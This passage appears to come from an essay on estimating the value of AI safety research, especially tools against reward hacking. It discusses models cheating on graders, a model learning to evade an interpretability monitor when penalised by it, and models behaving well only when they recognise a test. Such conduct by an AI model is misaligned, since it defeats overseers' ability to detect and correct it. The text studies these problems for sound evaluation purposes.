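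Lindsey reports that Anthropic now runs monitors in production that are based on tools for translating a model's internal activity into text, though these tools aren't reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For example, a lens might show that a model is representing the idea of a grader while it works, but someone would still have to decide whether the model was planning to deceive the grader or just trying to meet its requirements.

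As with written reasoning, penalising a model for what such a tool reveals could teach the model to evade the tool. Using it to find faulty environments would carry less of that risk.

The commercial motive for this research has probably grown, since Anthropic now needs the tools to monitor its own models. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* described a similar move towards practical problems by Google DeepMind's interpretability team. An outside group that builds another general-purpose lens may therefore add less than it would have a few years ago. It could add more by testing whether existing tools detect kinds of misbehaviour their builders didn't have in mind, or by continuing the slower research the companies have moved away from.

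### How to estimate transfer

The best way to estimate how well a method transfers to unseen failures is to hide some kinds of failure from the people who build it. One team could collect ten kinds of cheating and give a second team examples of six. The second team would develop a fix, which the first team would use without changing it. The first team would train several copies of a model, some with the fix and some without, and compare how often they cheat in the four ways the second team never saw.

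A single division into six and four could mislead, as the swapped words in GRAFT's toy environment show, so the teams should repeat the test with different kinds hidden. They should also avoid hiding kinds that closely resemble the known ones. If the builders already know that models edit timers, testing the fix on models that edit a second timer will make almost any fix look good.

Testing a fix for a rare failure takes many attempts. If a hidden kind of cheating occurs in 1% of attempts without the fix and 0.5% with it, the first team needs about 4,700 attempts from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The team also needs several training runs, because two runs of the same method can produce quite different models.

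To estimate counterfactual value, the researchers need a third version of the model with the fix the company would probably have used. Suppose hidden cheating occurs in 8% of attempts with no fix, 6% with the company's fix and 4% with the outside fix. The outside work should get credit for the full reduction of 4 percentage points until the company's fix would have arrived, and for 2 points after that.

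Another approach is to freeze a method and wait. A team could publish a monitor in January, leave it unchanged, and test it the following January on every new kind of cheating discovered since. This way, nobody has to guess which failures will be hard to foresee. The drawback is the delay, because companies may have replaced the models the monitor was built for by the time it is tested.

Later training could also undo the benefit. Anthropic had AI agents try to train away ten alignment failures, but did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive RL on other tasks. It also cautions that its evaluations are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use. A company that plans to keep training a model should measure transfer again after that training is finished.

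### Failures that nobody can check

All these tests use failures that someone can recognise. In the puzzle experiment, the researchers could run a complete test on every answer and count the cheating that the monitor missed. They couldn't do that for a long research plan whose mistakes no expert can find. A method might have a ratio of 0.8 on hidden coding tricks and close to zero on mistakes of that kind, and nobody could measure the difference.

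An AI can also get good results for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Researchers can expose this mistake by moving the coin, but they may not know what to change when an AI gives advice on questions nobody can answer.

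A capable model might also behave well because it recognises the test, even when a class of failures has been hidden from the method's builders. If the model cheats less on tasks that look like tests, the measured ratio could be far too high.

Researchers can partly extend the tests by using work that is hard, but not impossible, to check. For example, experts could spend a week checking an answer that the monitor has to judge in a minute, or researchers could plant a subtle error in a large dataset and see whether a model reports it. If the transfer ratio falls steadily as the work gets harder to check, a funder should expect it to be lower still for work that nobody can check.

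## How can the effects be added up in one estimate?

Transfer to invisible failures is hard to measure, but a funder has to give it some value before deciding whether to pay for a project. The same is true of the other three effects and of any harm. By converting everything into developer-months, the funder can add the effects up and compare the total with what the same money could do elsewhere. Most of the inputs will be guesses, and writing them down helps show which ones matter.

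### An imagined project

Suppose a nonprofit spends a year building a free tool that searches coding environments for scorers a model could tamper with and repairs them. Three leading developers and ten smaller ones could use it. Every input in the table is invented.

| Effect | Invented inputs | Developer-months |
|---|---|---|
| Sooner | 0.3 chance of adoption × 4 months × 3 leading developers | 3.6 |
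| Wider reach | 10 small developers × weight of 0.1 × 0.2 chance of adoption × 9 months | 1.8 |
| Better choice | 0.05 chance of changing the choice × 0.5 gain in quality × 24 months × 3 leading developers | 1.8 |
| Transfer | 0.1 chance that it works on invisible failures × 0.2 chance that nobody else would have built it × weight of 5 × 12 months × 3 leading developers | 3.6 |
| Harms | Faster capabilities, freed budgets and fewer warnings | −2.0 |
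| **Total** | | **8.8** |

The weight of 0.1 is based on the assumption that a small developer's models get about a tenth as much use as a leading developer's. The 0.5 gain in quality means the better fix prevents an extra half of the harm from cheating. With the weight of 5, a month of protection from an invisible failure counts five times as much as one from a visible failure, because people can limit the damage from a failure they know about.

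The harms might consist of 1 developer-month from faster capabilities progress, 0.5 from companies moving money from safety to other work, and 0.5 from preventing an alarming incident that would have prompted people to act.

A project with a positive total may still not be the best use of the money. If the same money could fund research on a failure no company has noticed, and the same method valued that research at 12 developer-months, the funder should choose that research instead.

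### Which inputs decide the answer

The next table changes one input at a time, except in the last row.

| Change | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 8.8 |
| One month's lead instead of four | 6.1 |
| Twelve months' lead | 16.0 |
| Small developers weighted at 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 12.4 |
| Invisible failures weighted at 1 instead of 5 | 5.9 |
| Invisible failures weighted at 50 | 41.2 |
| Harms of 12 instead of 2 | −1.2 |
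| A sceptic's inputs | −0.5 |

Cutting the lead from four months to one lowers the total by less than a third. Someone who thinks companies are close behind on reward hacking could therefore still find the project worthwhile if they accept the other inputs.

The weight on invisible failures matters much more. At a weight of 50, transfer makes up more than four-fifths of the benefit, and the other three effects hardly change the decision. Experiments on coding models will not settle disagreements about this weight. Someone who thinks hidden misbehaviour could end in a permanent loss of control over AI might choose 50 or higher, while someone who mainly expects spreadsheet errors might choose 1.

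The sceptic in the last row thinks leading developers have a 0.1 chance of adopting the tool and would gain only one month, which is worth 0.3 developer-months. The sceptic gives small developers a 0.05 chance of adopting it and a gain of three months, which is worth 0.15. The sceptic also gives the tool a 0.01 chance of changing a company's choice of fix for a year, which is worth 0.18. The sceptic's two probabilities for transfer are 0.05 and 0.1, which make transfer worth 0.9. The benefits total about 1.5 developer-months, which is less than the harms of 2.

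But the sceptic has assumed that adoption is much less likely without reducing the harms to match. A tool that hardly anyone uses can't free much of a company's budget or speed up its models. If the harms fell in proportion to adoption by the leading developers, they would be about 0.7, and the total would be slightly positive. To show that the project is harmful, the sceptic therefore has to argue that it does harm when companies use it, not just that they won't use it.

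Even this sceptic would get a total of 7.6 with a weight of 50 and the original harms. Averaging the totals for weights of 5 and 50 would be misleading, because few people hold the view that the average represents. In the replies to *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?* (Trazzi, 2025), the researcher Neel Nanda suggests estimating what an extra million dollars would achieve under each of several stated worldviews. A funder could then use the estimate for the worldview closest to its own.

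### Counting the same month twice

The three leading developers appear in three rows of the estimate, so it's easy to count the same protection more than once. Suppose a company adopts the tool in March and would have had its own fix in July. Without the tool, it would have had no fix from March to June, so those months belong under "sooner". From July onwards, only the difference in quality between the two fixes counts, under "better choice". If the 24 months for the better choice also began in March, the estimate would include four months twice and be 0.3 developer-months too high.

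A larger error could come from counting part of the gain in quality twice. Repairing an environment may be better than penalising cheating mainly because it doesn't push the model towards cheating that the monitor misses. In that case, the 1.8 developer-months for the better choice already include the benefit of avoiding some invisible failures, and the estimate shouldn't count that benefit again under transfer.

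One way to avoid both mistakes is to make a table with a row for each developer and a column for each month. Each cell records how much harm the developer's fixes would prevent with and without the project, separately for visible and invisible failures. The difference is added to the total once, whichever effect caused it.

The estimate should also count the money a company saves, but only once. *List of ways in which cost-effectiveness estimates can be misleading* gives the example of a charity that hands out medicine people would otherwise have bought. However well the medicine works, the charity's contribution is the money those people save. Similarly, if outside researchers build a tool that a company would have built by the same date, they save the company some engineers' time. That saving could be a benefit or a harm, depending on what the engineers do instead.

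### Guesses that depend on each other

Multiplying average values can give the wrong answer when the inputs are correlated. The estimate for "sooner" uses a 0.3 chance of adoption and a four-month lead. But companies may be most willing to adopt fixes for problems they are already working on, where the lead is short. Suppose half of the fixes have a 0.5 chance of adoption and a one-month lead, while the other half have a 0.1 chance and a seven-month lead. The averages are still 0.3 and four months, but the expected value for three developers is 1.8 developer-months instead of 3.6. If the seven-month lead went with the 0.5 chance and the one-month lead with the 0.1 chance, it would be 5.4.

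The two probabilities for transfer have a similar problem. The second should be the chance that nobody else would have built the tool, given that it works on invisible failures. A tool that works might be so useful that several companies would soon have built one. If that lowered the chance from 0.2 to 0.05, transfer would be worth 0.9 developer-months. But if the tool worked because of an unusual idea, the chance might be 0.5, and transfer would be worth 9.

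Multiplying many guesses also compounds small errors. Transfer has four uncertain inputs, not counting the number of leading developers. If all four are twice as high as they should be, the result is 16 times too high. If each is typically wrong by a factor of two, but the errors are independent and go in either direction, the result is typically wrong by a factor of about four.

GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, found this kind of compounding in its own work. Its *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) describes a programme that installed chlorine dispensers near places where people collect water. GiveWell had expected about half the people nearby to use them, but the true figure was closer to a sixth. Staff monitoring the programme had departed from its written rules in several ways, such as how they chose households to interview and how they read the chlorine tests. Julie Faller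 of GiveWell attributed the gap to "3 to 4 biases, you multiply them all through". GiveWell became suspicious only because a separate study happened to cover some of the same areas.

### Judging only the successes

People who argue about the value of safety research tend to discuss projects that became famous, such as RLHF. A funder who estimated the value of a typical project from those cases would be far too optimistic. Suppose a foundation pays for 20 tools, and one produces 60 developer-months while the others produce nothing. The average is 3 developer-months per tool, but anyone who studied only the tool they had heard of would estimate 60.

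Famous cases can also make harm look more common than it is. Hardly anyone would have argued about whether RLHF sped up AI if RLHF had never been used outside the laboratory.

GiveWell's reviews show why a funder should review disappointing projects too. GiveWell expected a $17 million grant for a Nigerian vaccination programme to prevent about 4,000 deaths. It later estimated that the grant had prevented about 8,000, mainly because the programme cost half as much per child as expected. If GiveWell had reviewed that grant but not the chlorine dispensers, it might have concluded that its forecasts were too cautious.

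### Giving out more than 100% of the credit

Some fixes need contributions from more than one group. Suppose an outside team writes a repair tool and a company engineer adapts it to the company's software. Together they produce 10 developer-months, and neither would have produced anything alone. Each therefore has a counterfactual value of 10, and the two values add up to 20.

This can lead funders to overpay. Suppose two foundations each think a developer-month is worth $100,000. One pays $900,000 for the outside team, and the other pays $900,000 for the engineer. Each believes it has bought 10 developer-months, worth $1 million, at a discount, but together they have spent $1.8 million on the same 10 developer-months.

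Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a different way to divide the credit. A contributor's Shapley value is the value they add on joining, averaged over every order in which the contributors could have joined. If the team joins first, it adds nothing and the engineer then adds 10. If the engineer joins first, the team adds 10. Each therefore gets 5. According to the forum's reference entry on *Shapley values*, the shares always sum to the total, and people who contribute the same amount get the same credit.

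Shapley values can mislead a funder when a company would have done the work anyway. Suppose the company and an outside team would each have produced the same complete fix, worth 10, on the same day. Whichever joins first adds 10 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 5. But if the company is certain to build its fix, paying the outside team adds nothing to safety, so a funder who can't influence the company should use the counterfactual value of zero.

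Shapley values are more useful for dividing credit afterwards, or for planning together. If the company and the foundation each expect the other to pay for the fix, it may not get built. They could avoid this by agreeing in advance to share the cost.

Credit can also sum to more than 100% without anyone having made a mistake. Christiano had objected that credit on the scale Habryka gave ChatGPT would add up to too much, but he later pointed out a flaw in his objection. The variances of independent causes add up to the total variance, but the sizes of their effects don't add up to the size of the total change.

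Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, measures how far a quantity typically strays. Suppose 100 independent events can each raise or lower investment by $10 billion. Their effects sum to $1 trillion in size, but many of them cancel out, so investment typically varies by only:

√(100 × 10²) = $100 billion

Each event changes investment by $10 billion but accounts for only 1% of the variance. Habryka agreed that he had been thinking about the mathematics slightly wrongly. He had put the variation that depended on products at $50 billion to $125 billion. If that range describes a standard deviation, the $10 billion he attributed to ChatGPT accounts for only 0.6% to 4% of the variance.

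That makes his $10 billion easier to believe, but the variation in investment still limits how large the effects can be. If each of the 100 events had an effect of $50 billion, investment would typically vary by $500 billion. If it varies much less, either the claims are too large, or the events are fewer or less independent than people think.

The same test works for lead times. Suppose the date when companies fix a failure typically varies by 10 months. Then 25 independent influences could each move it by two months, which adds up to 50 months. A project that claims two of those months may be right, but a foundation that paid for all 25 can't claim to have brought the fix forward by 50 months unless it has checked what would have happened without any of them.

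### What earlier estimates measured

People in other fields have estimated the value of bringing something forward. GiveWell's *Centre for Pesticide Suicide Prevention* (2021) evaluates a charity that helps governments identify and ban pesticides that people often use in suicides. GiveWell assumed that the charity brought bans forward by nine years. It started with ten years as a reasonable default for policy changes, then subtracted one because countries were already moving towards such bans. It expected bans in Nepal to prevent about 380 deaths a year, or about 3,400 over nine years. If Nepal would have passed the bans three years later without the charity, the figure would be about 1,100. GiveWell calls the nine-year assumption very uncertain.

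GiveWell had better evidence that the charity made a difference in Nepal at all. An official who led the relevant technical committee said that before the charity arrived, pesticide suicide had not been a major focus and nobody knew which pesticides people used most. GiveWell was 95% confident that the bans would not have happened without the charity. It gave the charity much less credit for bans in India because it thought they would probably have happened anyway.

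Rethink Priorities' *Exposure to lead paint in low- and middle-income countries* estimates that introducing bans on lead paint twice as fast would save between 150,000 and 5.9 million years of healthy life over 100 years. The upper figure is about 39 times the lower one, even though researchers know far more about the effects of lead than about those of hidden cheating.

Most estimates for AI safety have not measured what research is worth when companies would eventually have paid for it. For example, a forum post from around 2020 estimated how much academic researchers contribute to long-term AI safety without setting out to work on it. It started with roughly 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI. It then estimated how much of their work on capabilities also helps with short-term safety, and how much short-term safety work also helps to control much more advanced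 AI. It treated each unit of this work as 80% less effective than work aimed at the long-term problem. Even so, it concluded that academia probably contributes at least about as much as the people who work on the problem deliberately.

The 80% discount was a guess. If 2% of 90,000 academics do relevant work, that is 1,800 people, or the equivalent of 360 dedicated researchers after the discount. One commenter thought the right discount could be as low as 10% or as high as 98%, which would give 1,620 or 36. The post's author later judged the numbers wrong but the argument sound, and wanted someone to replace the headcount with almost any measure of productivity. A headcount can show that a subject is less neglected than it seems, but it can't show when a company would have fixed a particular failure.

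The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, commissioned models that compare training programmes, workshops and prizes by the number of quality-adjusted research years they add. The models weight each researcher's time by role, ability and the relevance of the subject, then subtract the research that would have happened without the programme. They estimate how much research a programme adds, but not what that research achieves.

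The results depend heavily on how the value of research changes over time. In the models, research loses 20% of its value with each year of delay, so one research year now is worth about six in eight years' time. If research instead became 20% more valuable each year, one research year now would be worth only 0.23 of a year then. These two assumptions give values that differ by a factor of about 26, which could determine whether it is better to fund students or people who already work in the field.

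Other estimates try to value a whole career. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) multiplies the chance of an AI catastrophe by how much research might reduce it, one researcher's share of the work, the number of people at stake, and a 30% chance that nobody equally good would have taken the job. The result is equivalent to donating $5.1 million a year to GiveWell's recommended charities. Hazem calls the 30% a "judgment call" and found no empirical measurements of it.

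A member of the forecasting group Samotsvety then pointed out that Hazem had used 0.75% as the group's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, when its published figure was 25%. Correcting that input alone would raise the answer to roughly $170 million a year. Hazem left the article unchanged and warned that other numbers were probably wrong too.

In the comments, Michael Dickens said the calculation's biggest gap was the possibility that safety research does harm, for instance by making AI easier to sell. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that the hard part is making sure the effect is positive at all, since even worthless research takes attention away from better work. If he is right, the harms the sceptic counts should stay above zero even when nobody adopts the tool.

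*Estimates of the Expected Utility Gain of AI Safety Research* puts the value of a year of one person's work at about 40 years of life saved in its low estimate and about a million in its middle estimate. The low estimate assumes a 1% chance that the whole field reduces the risk of extinction by 1%, and the middle one assumes a 50% chance of a 5% reduction. Both divide the field's effect by the number of researchers, so they measure the average researcher's contribution rather than what one more person would add.

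A commenter on Jordan Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* (2022) explains why additional researchers contribute less than the average. If 1,000 researchers have some chance of averting a disaster, 500 would probably have much more than half that chance. Suppose the chances are 10% and 7%. The 1,000 researchers then contribute an average of 0.01 percentage points each, but the second 500 add only 0.006 each. The same applies to a company that already has many people working on reward hacking.

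In reply to Trazzi, Dickens and Claire Zabel gave some reasons why nobody has built a GiveWell for AI safety. Dickens said that authors would have to make up highly uncertain inputs, and that readers would disagree about them and get radically different results. Zabel, who had worked at GiveWell before working on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy, added that the field changes too fast for an estimate to stay useful for long. Dickens still thought people should make more such estimates.

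### Records that would improve the next estimate

Funders, researchers and companies could replace some of the guesses with measurements if they kept better records. Before publishing a tool, the team could write down the forecasts behind its estimate, such as a 30% chance that each leading developer will use the tool within six months. After ten projects, the funder could compare these forecasts with how often developers used the tools.

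A safety team's records should include two forecasts, one of when companies will have a fix if the team publishes and another of when they will have one if it doesn't. GiveWell's forecasts about pesticide bans covered only whether a ban would happen, not whether the charity would cause it. In 2017, two staff members put the chance that Nepal would ban one of its three most commonly used suicide pesticides at 33% and 55%, and it did. They gave lower chances for similar bans in India, which did not happen by the deadline.

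A team with several repairs ready could release them in random order, a few months apart. If companies fixed the published faults much sooner than the unpublished ones, the difference would be good evidence of lead time. However, some users would wait longer for protection.

Companies could also publish short statements of which outside work they used, whether they took an idea, some code or a complete environment, and what their own staff had already begun. The official in Nepal gave GiveWell this last kind of information. Xiaomi's statement that it used the public repair to SWE-bench would be even more helpful if Xiaomi had estimated when it would have found the leak itself.

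Someone should check these statements, because a company may thank an outside team for a tool its engineers never use. GiveWell paid an independent group to repeat the chlorine measurements where the original monitors had taken them. An evaluator inside an AI company could similarly check whether current training uses the tool and whether engineers have disabled parts of it.

Finally, funders could plan the follow-up when they make a grant. GiveWell's *May 2026 Updates* (2026) reports that GiveWell published its first reviews of past grants in 2025 and now does them regularly as part of its research. One review found that a 2021 grant for fortified flour had done much better than expected, and GiveWell renewed its support with $10 million. AI safety funders can't wait that long, since a fix may be obsolete within two years. They could check after three, six and twelve months who uses the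 tool, whether companies have built their own versions, and whether models have found ways around it. If reviewing every project would cost too much, they could choose a random sample, so that forgotten projects are as likely to be reviewed as famous ones.
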